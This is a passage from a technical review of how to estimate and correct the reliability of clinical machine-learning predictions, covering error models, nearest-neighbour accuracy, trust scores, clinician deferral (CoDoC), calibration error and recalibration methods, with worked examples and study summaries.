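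Reversing the model for people it gets wrong runs into the same difficulty. Greene and colleagues trained models on correctly classified people in one dataset, reversed the signs of the models' inputs, and applied the models to misclassified people in another. The reversed models were right 64% of the time between Yale and UCLA and 76% of the time between Yale and the Human Connectome Project, but the researchers needed the true scores to decide whose inputs to reverse. The high accuracy is also partly a result of testing only on misclassified people, because if two models give similar labels, reversing one will tend to correct the other's mistakes.

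### Weaker links in later studies

O'Neill, Pax and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting cognitive functioning in early psychosis*, repeated much of the analysis with 92 patients who had recently developed psychosis. Their models predicted whether patients scored high or low on total cognition, fluid cognition (abilities such as working memory) and crystallized cognition (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary). The models misclassified 38% of patients more than half the time on total cognition and 32% on each of the other two measures, so the errors again fell repeatedly on particular people.

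The covariates explained much less about who those people were. The researchers tested eight, including age, sex, race and head motion, and found only two that were related to errors. Both relationships were for total cognition, and each appeared in only one group. Among low scorers, the models made more errors on patients whose parents had higher socioeconomic status (a correlation of 0.39). Among high scorers, they made more errors on patients who had taken antipsychotic drugs for longer (0.35). Both results fit the stereotype explanation, because low scorers in this sample tended to have parents of lower status and to have been treated for longer.

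However, testing eight covariates in two groups makes 16 tests for total cognition alone, and we would expect about one of those to fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance. The two p-values, 0.017 and 0.033, are not small enough to rule out chance. O'Neill and colleagues call the correlations marginal. They also lacked education data for many patients, so they could not test education, one of the strongest covariates in the Yale study.

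The results on age may differ because the Yale sample included people from across the adult lifespan. As Greene and colleagues point out, a sample of people of the same age would show no relationship between age and performance. A covariate can become a stereotype only if it varies in the training sample and is associated with the outcome there.

In *How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes relate to individual characteristics?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the errors of brain-based models for over 100 behavioural measures were linked to eight personal and scan-related characteristics. They studied two groups of young people (4,278 and 432) and one of young adults (784). Head motion, head shape and size, and sex or gender were consistently related to errors on multiple measures, but the researchers do not single out age. In the younger groups,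 predictions about mental health and about social and emotional traits were especially prone to errors linked to personal characteristics, which is a problem for using brain scans in early psychiatric diagnosis.

A statistically convincing link can still be too weak to help with one person. In *Similar minds age alike* (2026), Zufiria-Gerbolés, Sun and colleagues predicted the ages of 632 healthy adults from three kinds of brain network, then looked for factors that correlated with the errors. All three models tended to overestimate the ages of people with more small-vessel damage in the brain's white matter, but the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.14. The damage therefore accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in errors (0.14 squared).

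The other covariates that predicted errors differed between models. One model estimated women to be younger than men, another underestimated the ages of people who did well on a test of fluid intelligence, and the third did neither. An error model built for one classifier may therefore not work for another, even when both predict the same variable for the same people.

Comparing overall accuracy across published studies is a poor way to learn whether age or other facts about a person predict errors. *A meta-analysis and systematic review of single vs. multimodal neuroimaging techniques* found no difference in psychosis classifiers' performance by age or gender, but it probably had too little data to detect one.

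### Giving the classifier the covariates instead

If age helps to predict errors, the developer could instead give it to the classifier as an input. With two classes, the two approaches differ little. Suppose that 80 of 100 older people score low, and the classifier labels 80% of low scorers and 50% of high scorers correctly, as before. It labels 26 people "high", but only 10 of them truly score high. An error model would give those labels a confidence of 38%, which is the same as giving "low" a probability of 62%. The obvious response is to change the label to "low" rather than abstain. With three or more classes, the response is less obvious, because the developer may know that a label is probably wrong without knowing which of the others is right.

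Changing those 26 labels would raise accuracy among these older people from 74% to 80%. It would also label every one of them "low" based on age alone, ignoring their brain scans, and get all 20 high scorers wrong.

Omidvarnia, Sasse and colleagues (2024), in *Individual characteristics outperform resting-state fMRI for the prediction of behavioral phenotypes*, used data from 20,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict fluid intelligence, processing speed and two kinds of memory. Age, gender and head size alone predicted all four better than scans of the resting brain did. Predictions from these three facts stopped improving before the sample reached 500 people, while those from brain scans kept improving until about 2,000.

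Brain researchers often remove the influence of age and similar facts before training a model, because they want to learn about the brain. Doing so made the predictions in this study less accurate. With the influence of all three facts removed, the best correlation for fluid intelligence was about 0.14. The scans also predicted age and gender, generally more accurately than they predicted the four abilities.

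Omidvarnia and colleagues make a good case for including the covariates in the classifier when a clinic only wants the best prediction. An error model is still useful when the clinic can't retrain the classifier, as with a commercial product, or when a covariate affects measurement quality. For example, head motion can corrupt a scan, and a clinic has good reason to repeat a corrupted scan instead of treating the movement as evidence about the patient's memory.

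### Whether to use race or sex

Using race or sex in a confidence score is more contentious than using head motion. The main argument for including them is that leaving them out can hide errors. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) shows how, using a model that relies on a clinician's action as a clue to the patient's true condition. Suppose the clue is right for 90% of patients in one group and 60% in another, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. A model trained without group membership would attach 75% confidence to every label, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Because 75% is the correct average, a check on the whole population would not reveal either error.

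Removing race from the inputs doesn't stop a model's errors from depending on it either, as the Yale models showed, and the model may still have information about race. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) tested how well models could identify patients' sex, age group and self-reported race from tissue slides. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.75 for race from breast tissue, depending on how the researchers set up the training, and at most 0.57 from bladder tissue, so the amount of information varies widely between tissues.

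Critics often object that race is a poor stand-in for whatever causes the errors. Greene and colleagues describe it as a proxy that is neither biological nor causal and conceals large differences in culture, identity and experience. They recommend replacing it with variables that explain more. If the cause is the quality of a person's schooling, a score based on race will be too low for a Black patient who went to an excellent school and too high for a white patient who went to a bad one. The neighbourhood measure that Marek used might do better, although a patient could reasonably object to being judged by postcode too.

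Lowering confidence is also a weak remedy if the predictions are wrong in a consistent direction. Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, compared African American and white participants matched on factors such as age, gender and head motion. Models trained on mixed samples generally made larger errors for the African American participants. In a sample of children aged 9 to 11, the models underestimated cognitive scores, and tended to overestimate rule-breaking and aggression, more for African American children than for white children. A low confidence score would indicate that such a prediction may be wrong, but not in which direction. An abstention rule based on that score would withhold more predictions from African American children, who would be better served by corrected predictions.

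Training on more suitable data helps, but may not close the accuracy gap between groups. When Li and colleagues trained models only on African American participants, accuracy for that group improved but stayed lower than for white participants.

A possible reason is that results vary more widely in some groups than in others. Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*, studied 3,892 white and 844 Black children and found 20 behavioural measures that brain scans could predict at least modestly. The average squared error was larger for Black children on 18 of the 20, yet the correlation between predicted and actual scores was higher for Black children on 15. Both can be true because a wider spread of scores allows larger errors, while a wider spread in the brain measures tends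 to raise the correlation. In simulations, differences in spread produced unequal errors even when brain and behaviour were related in the same way in both groups. The researchers attribute the differences in spread to unequal social conditions, not to anything inherent in race.

A developer could therefore conclude that the models were more reliable for Black children by looking only at correlations, or less reliable by looking only at squared errors. The size of the likely error matters more than the correlation to someone about to act on one child's predicted score.

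On balance, the case for recording race and sex and comparing errors between groups is much stronger than the case for using them in every confidence score. Without that comparison, nobody would know if the score were too high for one group. If there is a gap, the developer can first try better measurements, more suitable training data and covariates closer to the cause. If race or sex still improves the error ranking on new people after these changes, leaving it out means knowingly giving some patients a confidence score that is too high. Small groups limit this approach. For example, the autism app's study had too few neurotypical Black toddlers to estimate how age or recording quality changes the error rate among them.

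All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Greene and colleagues warn that common cognitive tests can be biased, for instance when people take them in a language other than their first. Suppose a bilingual woman gets an unfairly low score on such a test, while the classifier labels her "high". The developer marks that label as an error, and the error model learns to predict errors when people like her are labelled "high". Adding race or first language as a covariate would make the model reproduce the test's bias more precisely, and held-out data scored with the same test would not reveal the problem.

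## Using the model's record on earlier cases

An error model summarises a classifier's past mistakes in a formula. A more direct approach is to find earlier patients who resemble the new one and count how often the classifier was right about them. The developer doesn't have to guess which facts cause errors, but needs enough similar patients with known outcomes.

### Accuracy among the most similar cases

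Local accuracy is the share of correct labels among the k held-out cases most similar to the new one. Suppose a hospital finds 20 earlier patients who closely resemble the woman with chest pain, and the classifier was right for 18 of them. The raw share is 90%, but 20 cases are too few to settle the accuracy for patients like her. One way to allow for this is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, and update it with the 20 results. The new estimate is

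(number correct + 1) / (k + 2) = 19/22 = 86%

with a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 97%.

Her doctor might object that the 20 include men and people in their seventies. A stricter match gives a group that is more like her but smaller, as in these invented records.

| Earlier patients matched | Labelled correctly | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with chest pain | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
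| 20 who also have similar symptoms | 18 | 86% | 70% to 97% |
| 5 who are also women of her age | 5 | 86% | 54% to nearly 100% |

A perfect record on five patients gives the same estimate as 18 correct out of 20, but with only five patients, the model's true accuracy could be barely above 50%.

The number of neighbours falls just as fast in real datasets. For the master's thesis *Estimating Pointwise Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Context*, Correia (2025) counted how many neighbours patients had within different distances in a dataset on deaths from heart disease. Patients had an average of 198 neighbours within a distance of 0.223 and 3 within 0.087. Correia chose 0.107, which gave an average of 9. If the classifier were right for all 9, the 95% interval for its accuracy on similar patients would still run from 69% to nearly 100%.

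A uniform prior is an odd starting point when the developer already knows that the classifier is right 90% of the time overall. An alternative is to pull the local figure towards the overall one:

estimate = r × local accuracy + (1 − r) × overall accuracy, where r = k / (k + β)

The developer chooses β, the number of similar cases at which the two figures count equally. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) uses a weight of this form to estimate how common each class is near a new case, and reduces the weight further if the case lies between clusters of earlier ones. With β = 10, a record of 2 correct out of 5 gives an estimate of 73% instead of 40%. This stops a few unlucky cases from discrediting a sound prediction, but it also hides a real local failure until the classifier has got more patients wrong.

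All of this depends on how similarity is defined. Most methods treat measurements as coordinates and compute the straight-line distance between patients, so the result depends on the units. Suppose the woman is 58 and has a level of 0.01 for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A man of 59 in the middle of a heart attack, with a level of 0.50, is 1.1 away from her. A woman of 68 with a level of 0.01 is 10 away, so the search would pick the man. Rescaling each measurement removes the effect of the units, but someone still has to decide how much each one should count, and a hundred irrelevant laboratory values can outweigh the two that matter.

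### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that uses the true labels of earlier cases but ignores whether the classifier got them right:

trust score = distance to the nearest case of any other class / distance to the nearest case of the predicted class

If the classifier labels the woman "not ill", and the nearest healthy patient is at a distance of 2 and the nearest ill patient at 3, her trust score is 3/2, or 1.5. If the nearest ill patient were at 1, her score would be 0.5, a warning that she looks more like the ill patients. The method first discards a fraction of each class, made up of patients with few others nearby, so that one odd or mislabelled patient doesn't decide the result.

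On five small benchmark datasets and three types of classifier, the trust score identified both correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as the researchers trained a neural network to higher accuracy. For image recognition it gave little or no improvement, even when they measured distances between the network's internal activations instead of between pixels. These results are discouraging for using the trust score on medical scans, but less so for using it on a table of a dozen clinical measurements.

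Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. But even the best classifier makes errors when outcomes are noisy, so the guarantee concerns only labels that differ from the ones it would give, and these are only some of the wrong labels.

The trust score is a ratio, so it also discards the actual distances. A patient whose nearest healthy and ill neighbours are at distances of 20 and 30 also scores 1.5, even though nobody in the data resembles her. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) keeps that information by combining the classifier's output with the new case's similarity to several neighbours in every class.

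### Density and local fit

Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, call a prediction reliable only if it passes two checks. The density check asks whether the patient resembles the training data at all:

density score = 1 − (measurements outside the training borders / all measurements)

A patient with 2 of 40 measurements outside the borders scores 0.95. The check tests each measurement separately, so it can miss impossible combinations, such as a toddler's height with an adult's weight. The local-fit check requires local accuracy to exceed a threshold.

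They tested the checks on intensive care records, using a random forest that predicted whether patients would die in hospital. To imitate a biased dataset, they trained it only on men and tested it on 3,166 patients, 72% of them women. They compared the checks with a rule based on the forest's own uncertainty.

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Wrong labels (selective risk) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,166 (100%) | 477 (15.1%) |
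| Passed density and local fit | 1,424 (45%) | 0 |
| Low uncertainty according to the forest | 2,139 (68%) | 129 (6.0%) |

The published counts for the two checks leave out 10 missed deaths. Even if all 10 were among the accepted predictions, selective risk would be only 0.7%.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the forest was a poor model. It identified only 31 of the 478 patients who died, and labelling everyone a survivor would have been right for only one fewer patient. When a model labels nearly everyone a survivor, its local accuracy is close to the local survival rate, so the local-fit check mostly selected patients whose neighbours had lived. Only 8 of the 1,424 accepted patients (0.6%) died, compared with about 27% of the others. A doctor would learn more from whether the check accepted a patient than from the forest's label. The comparison with the forest's own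 uncertainty is also uneven, because that rule accepted about 50% more patients, and a stricter threshold might have removed many of its errors.

Nicora and colleagues allow the neighbours to come from the training data. This is risky because the classifier may have made almost no errors on those cases, which is also the risk in fitting an error model to them. The risk was lower for their forest than for most, because every final group in its trees had to contain at least 10 patients.

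They also excluded every patient with a missing value, which few clinics can do. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) accounts for missing values in a reliability score for diagnoses of parkinsonian disorders. It uses past errors to fit a model with six inputs, including how much important information is missing, how far two models disagree, and how much the prediction depends on assumptions about the missing values.

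Two studies from 2025 support combining the checks. Correia extended a comparison that Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*, had published earlier that year. The thesis compared five methods on two clinical tasks, deciding whether patients needed inpatient care and predicting deaths from heart disease. The most stable was a product of three numbers:

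reliability = density × share of neighbours whose true label matches the prediction × share of neighbours to whom the classifier gives the same label

Suppose a patient has 6 neighbours, where 9 would count as full density. If 5 of the 6 truly have the predicted label and the classifier gives all 6 that label, the reliability is 0.67 × 0.83 × 1 = 0.56. This score is useful for ranking predictions, but it doesn't mean the prediction has a 56% chance of being correct.

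*RelAI* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) automates both checks. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress records and rebuild them, detects unfamiliar patients, and a second model estimates local performance. In patients with multiple sclerosis, the predictions marked as reliable were more accurate. The reliability label was also associated with patients' sex, place of residence and eye symptoms, so a clinic that acted only on predictions marked as reliable would serve some groups more than others.

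Small datasets remain the hardest case. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* tries to stabilise confidence scores by recomputing them over many random splits of the few labelled cases, but includes no test on outside or future patients.

### An "unreliability score" for heart patients

Hospitals often use a risk formula without access to the patient records behind it, so they can't look up similar earlier patients. Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, designed a score that needs only summary statistics. They tested it on the GRACE score, which estimates the risk of dying within six months of a heart attack or a similar emergency. The data came from the Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events and covered 43,063 patients, of whom 7.15% died.

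The method builds a second, cruder risk model from the same training data and treats disagreement between the two as a warning. The researchers took 13,777 patients from the development of GRACE and computed the averages, spreads and correlations of their measurements, separately for those who died and those who survived. From these statistics they simulated at least a million patients of each kind and calculated a GRACE risk for each one. For a given GRACE risk r, let β be the number of times more common that risk is among simulated deaths than among simulated survivors, and let p be the overall death rate. Then

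second estimate = βp / (βp + 1 − p)

U = | second estimate − r |

where U is the unreliability score. For example, if p is 7.5%, a patient's GRACE risk is 30% and β is 4, the second estimate is 0.30/1.225, or 24%, and U is about 0.06.

The formula for U depends on the patient only through r, so two patients with the same GRACE risk always get the same U, however different their medical histories. Myers and colleagues first define a version that uses all of a patient's measurements, but they work with this one because it is easier to calculate. In practice, U is less specific to the patient than its name suggests, because it checks whether each level of predicted risk is plausible.

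They tested it on samples from the other 29,286 patients. GRACE overestimated the risk of death among the half with the highest U, while its predictions for the other half were well calibrated. The researchers also measured the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome in each group, and divided it by the error from predicting the group's own death rate for everyone in it. A value of 1 means the model does no better than predicting that rate. The half with high U did only modestly worse, and the researchers' chart magnifies the range from 0.89 to 0.912 to make the gap visible.

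The results were clearer for the 1% with the highest U (above 0.11). GRACE underestimated these patients' risk, its errors were significantly larger, and it was worse at ranking them by risk. The p-values are too small, however, because the researchers ran their tests across 100 overlapping samples of the same patients, and resampling doesn't add patients. U also drops the sign of the disagreement, which would be easy to keep. Without it, a doctor who sees a high value can't tell whether the estimated risk is too high or too low.

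The trust score did worse in the same test. GRACE underestimated risk for the 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores, but its normalised errors and its ranking were about as good for them as for everyone else. The researchers repeated the comparison with a model that predicts stroke in hospital. Its errors were smaller and its ranking was better for the patients with the lowest trust scores than for the rest. For the patients with the highest U, its ranking was worse, but the increase in error was not statistically significant. Only 85 of the 16,618 patients in the stroke data had a stroke in hospital, so neither result for these 1% groups is strong evidence.

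A low U is not reassuring, because two models that use the same measurements can agree on a useless estimate.

### Learning when to rely on a clinician

A low confidence score is a reason to consult a clinician only if the clinician is more likely to be right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that makes this comparison. CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome for each earlier case, and uses them to identify the scores at which the clinician was more often right.

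At a given score z, the AI gives every patient the same label. The benefit of sending those cases to the clinician is

λ × P(z, given ill) × (clinician's sensitivity at z − AI's sensitivity at z)
+ (1 − λ) × P(z, given healthy) × (clinician's specificity at z − AI's specificity at z)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC defers to the clinician wherever the total is positive. Suppose 100 earlier mammograms had scores just below the AI's cut-off, so the AI labelled them all "no cancer", and 10 of the women had cancer. If radiologists found 6 of the 10 but wrongly recalled 5 of the 90 healthy women, deferring would gain 6 detections at the price of 5 false alarms.

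Few earlier cases share any given score, so CoDoC smooths the records across neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, many different cut-offs fit the earlier cases equally well, and some fail on new ones. Smoothing made almost no difference with large sets of earlier cases, but it helped with a US dataset that had only 26 cancers to learn from.

The table gives sensitivity and then specificity for four of the tests. The UK test covered 25,856 women, and the tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people in Dhaka.

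| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, AI product 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, AI product 5 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

In the UK test, CoDoC would have cut recalls for further assessment from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. For tuberculosis, it performed significantly better than the AI alone with three of five commercial products, but not with the other two, including product 5. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues let the system choose up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and fitted it to the test data, an advantage it would not have in real use. Even then it barely improved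 on those two products, so their scores contained too little information about when the radiologist would do better.

CoDoC uses only the AI's score, so it treats a woman of 50 and a woman of 75 alike if their scores match. In the UK data, the AI's specificity was much worse than the radiologists' for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases, because more of their scores fell in the doubtful range. This closed much of the gap in specificity, but CoDoC did not outperform the radiologists in that group. Adding age to the deferral rule might help.

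All these results come from tests on old cases in which clinicians had given their opinions without seeing the AI's. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, called the medical setting "hypothetical" in its announcement.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In the UK test, the researchers followed women for 39 months to find cancers that screening had missed. A clinic would have to wait more than three years for equally complete records on today's mammograms, and by then it may have replaced its scanners or its AI. With shorter follow-up, it would count some wrong "no cancer" labels as correct.

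Selective testing does more damage because it can make the clinician look better than the AI. In the US dataset from the table, 13,780 of 14,148 examinations led to no biopsy, and the researchers counted a woman as having cancer only if a biopsy found it within 120 days. Suppose the AI flags 50 women whom the radiologist clears, and 5 of them have cancer. If nobody orders biopsies, the records show 50 false alarms by the AI and 50 correct decisions by the radiologist. CoDoC would learn from these records to defer to the radiologist in similar cases and would keep missing such cancers. This may partly explain why radiologists' sensitivity was 96.7% in the US data but 62.7% for the first reader in the UK data, which had longer follow-up. The tuberculosis study avoided the problem by giving everyone a laboratory test.

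Treatment can also prevent the outcome a model predicted. If doctors respond to a correct sepsis alarm with antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm is recorded as false. The model's record therefore gets worse as doctors respond better, and a confidence score based on that record would eventually give them reason to ignore alarms that had been saving lives. More data of the same kind won't correct this. The developer needs to know which patients were treated because of an alarm, and ideally what happened to similar patients who were not.

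### Records of one person over time

When a phone app predicts someone's mood every day, the most similar earlier cases may be that person's own. Individual records avoid the problem of choosing comparable patients, but they contain less information than their length suggests, because errors tend to come in runs. If the app misreads someone on Monday, it will probably do so on Tuesday as well. When the correlation between one day's result and the next is ρ, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, n days are worth about

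n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, a record of 20 days is worth about 7.

Predicting relapse is harder still. Suppose a model predicts "no relapse" every week for a man who stays well for 50 weeks. All 50 predictions are correct, so the formula with the uniform prior gives a 51/52, or 98%, chance that the next one will be too. But the record contains no relapses, so it offers no evidence about whether the model would detect one. To assess that, the developer has to use other people's relapses, which again means deciding who is similar to the man.

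*SGC-RML* (2026), a system for following people with Parkinson's disease over time, can reject doubtful cases. Its developers used five datasets but could fully demonstrate its calibration and handling of doubtful cases on only one. On a second, they demonstrated a version for numerical scores. On two others, they report how much results varied between people or between training runs. Variation between people should be checked first, because if a model is equally accurate for everyone, pooling their records gives a more precise confidence score than keeping them separate.

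## Checking and correcting calibration

The autism app's vote shares showed how much a confidence score can differ from actual accuracy. A developer can measure this gap by comparing confidence scores with results on held-out data, and can often correct it.

### Comparing stated confidence with accuracy

The developer sorts held-out predictions into bins of similar confidence, such as 70% to 80%, and calculates the average confidence and accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

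The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × | accuracy − average confidence |

Suppose a classifier makes 200 held-out predictions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
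|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 29 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 4 points |
| 95% | 100 | 92 | 92% | 3 points |

The calibration error is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.0 percentage points. All three points on the diagram would lie slightly below the diagonal, so the classifier looks a little overconfident. The calibration error doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident, which is one reason to draw the diagram as well.

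The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

A lower Brier score is better. At 80% confidence, each correct label adds 0.04 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.64. The average over all 200 predictions is 0.144. Only about 0.001 of that comes from the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy in the table. The rest would remain even if the two matched exactly, because each confidence level contains both right and wrong labels.

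The Brier score is therefore poor at detecting small calibration problems but good for comparing models. Models A and B in the first section both have a calibration error of zero, but B has the better Brier score (0.084 against 0.090) because it separates safer labels from riskier ones. Model C has the worst, at 0.098, because its inflated scores raise the Brier score by more than its better ranking lowers it. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) reports the Brier score alongside calibration error for this reason.

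### How much of the gap is chance

If the true accuracy in a bin is 80% and the bin holds 50 cases, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The estimate is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the 76% in the table could easily come from a classifier whose true accuracy is 80%. To narrow that to 3 points either way, the developer would need about 680 cases in that bin alone.

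Chance also inflates the calibration error, because gaps in either direction add to it. If the classifier in the table were perfectly calibrated, tests of this size would still give an average calibration error of about 3.4 points, so the measured 3.0 is not evidence of a problem. A developer can make the same comparison for any model by simulation. The developer treats each stated confidence as the true chance of a correct label, draws random results, recomputes the calibration error, and repeats this a thousand times.

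Measured calibration error also depends on the number of bins. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reports that the same predictions from an intensive-care model gave an error of 1.85 points with 5 bins and 3.26 with 50. Narrow bins hold fewer cases, so their estimates are noisier, but wide bins can hide real errors by averaging scores that are too high with others that are too low. Putting an equal number of cases in each bin at least prevents some from being nearly empty. A published calibration error means little without the number of cases and the method used to choose the bins.

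### Errors that cancel between groups

Checking calibration only across the whole population can miss a serious problem, even in a very large test. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to 400 labels, 200 for younger people and 200 for older people.

| | Labels at 80% confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Older people | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Everyone | 400 | 320 | 80% |

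The overall calibration error is zero, but confidence is 10 points too low for younger patients and 10 points too high for older ones. Older patients' labels are wrong 30% of the time, compared with the 20% implied by their confidence scores. A 75% confidence threshold would accept all 400 labels, even though only 70% of the older group's labels are correct.

Drawing a separate reliability diagram for each group is easy, but getting enough cases is difficult. With 200 people in each group, the 20-point difference is about five standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 20 in each, the same difference would be less than two standard errors.

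Fisch and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model's risks are right for one group and too low by a fixed amount for another. They have the model abstain when its confidence is unreliable, so that the remaining predictions are calibrated. A patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer will probably not develop it, so the label "no cancer" is fairly safe, but a doctor may plan care around the 30% and needs that number to be right. Fisch and colleagues trained a second network to recognise cases with unreliable confidence, using deliberately distorted versions of the training data, and reduced calibration error on image recognition and lung cancer tasks.

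Withholding unreliable scores makes sense when nobody knows how to correct them. In the example with two age groups, though, older people would get no confidence score even though the developer could tell them 70%.

### Methods of recalibration

Recalibration replaces a model's scores with corrected ones without retraining the model. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the model's raw score s on held-out cases:

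corrected risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

John Platt devised Platt scaling for support vector machines, classifiers that output a distance from the boundary between classes instead of a probability. The method multiplies each score by a number a, which stretches or compresses the scores, and adds a number b, which moves them all up or down. An S-shaped curve then converts the results to probabilities. Platt also suggested fitting the curve to targets slightly short of 0 and 1. With N ill people in the held-out data, their target is (N + 1)/(N + 2), the same adjustment as in the estimate of local accuracy. This stops a small sample from producing near-certain predictions.

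Temperature scaling is simpler still. It divides the model's log odds by a single number, T, which the developer chooses to best fit the held-out outcomes. At T = 2, a risk of 95% becomes 81%, 80% becomes 67%, and 50% stays at 50%. With more than two classes, the raw score of every class is divided by T before the model turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable class never changes. Temperature scaling suits neural networks, which are often overconfident throughout, but it can't help a model that gives everyone too high a risk, because it has no equivalent of b.

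Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve relating score to risk never falls. It sorts the held-out cases by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group has the lower observed frequency. For example, if four equal groups have frequencies of 20%, 50%, 40% and 80%, it merges the middle two and gives both 45%. This flexibility means it needs more data than methods that assume a specific curve shape. If the 10 highest-scoring people in a small sample all happen to be ill, isotonic regression will give the next person who scores that high a risk of 100%.

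Recalibration by group means fitting one of these corrections separately for each group. In the age example, a score of 80% would become 90% for younger people and 70% for older people.

| Method | What the developer fits | Held-out cases needed (rough guide) | Effect on the order of predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | A few hundred | None |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | A few hundred, with enough of the rarer outcome | None, if a is positive |
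| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase | A thousand or more | Creates ties but never reverses two people |
| Recalibration by group | A separate correction for each group | As above, in every group | Can reorder people from different groups |

Recalibrating by group can improve the error ranking as well as the calibration. When all 400 labels had 80% confidence, the error ranking scored 0.5, which is chance level. After the correction it scored 0.66, because the labels of younger people ranked above those of older people.

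Correcting calibration separately for each group takes a lot of data. Two age bands, two sexes and three hospitals make 12 groups, and estimating each group's accuracy to within 3 percentage points at just one level of confidence would take about 8,000 cases in total. For small groups, a developer can use the same slope a for every group and fit only b separately, or pull each group's correction towards the overall one.

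One common correction needs only the prevalence in the new setting, without individual outcomes. Under label shift, when only the proportion of ill people has changed, the developer can multiply each person's predicted odds of illness by the odds in the new population and divide by the odds in the old one. When the clinic's classifier from the first section moves from a population with 30% prevalence to one with 2%, this correction changes a risk of 79% to 16%, which matches the positive predictive value calculated in that section.

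Developers need one set of cases to fit a calibration correction and another to check it, whatever the method. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) applied temperature scaling to nine neural networks that sort images of cervical cells into five types. Combining two of the networks reduced the calibration error of the worst class by 36% compared with the best single network. But the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers had no fully independent data for fitting the temperature. They describe their calibration results as exploratory. They also report the worst class's calibration error alongside the overall figure, a practice worth copying.

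### Abstention in an intensive-care study

The study by Lechuga López and colleagues is a good test of how much a low calibration error guarantees. They used intensive care records from a Boston hospital to predict which of 25 conditions each patient had. Each of the 7,841 training examples paired a series of measurements from the patient's record with a chest X-ray. The share of patients in the training data with each condition ranged from 6% for upper respiratory disease to 45% for fluid and electrolyte disorders.

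The researchers trained one neural network on the records, another on the X-rays, and three, called MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra, on both. They measured performance mainly by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. The formula is the same as for error ranking, but here it compares patients with and without the condition instead of correct and incorrect labels.

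Next, they had the models abstain on the patients with the highest entropy. They varied the cut-off, recalculated AUROC among the remaining patients each time, and summarised the curve as the selective AUROC. If abstention removes the hardest cases, the selective AUROC should be higher than the ordinary AUROC. The table gives averages over the 25 conditions.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Overall calibration error (points) |
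|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.5 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.3 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1 |
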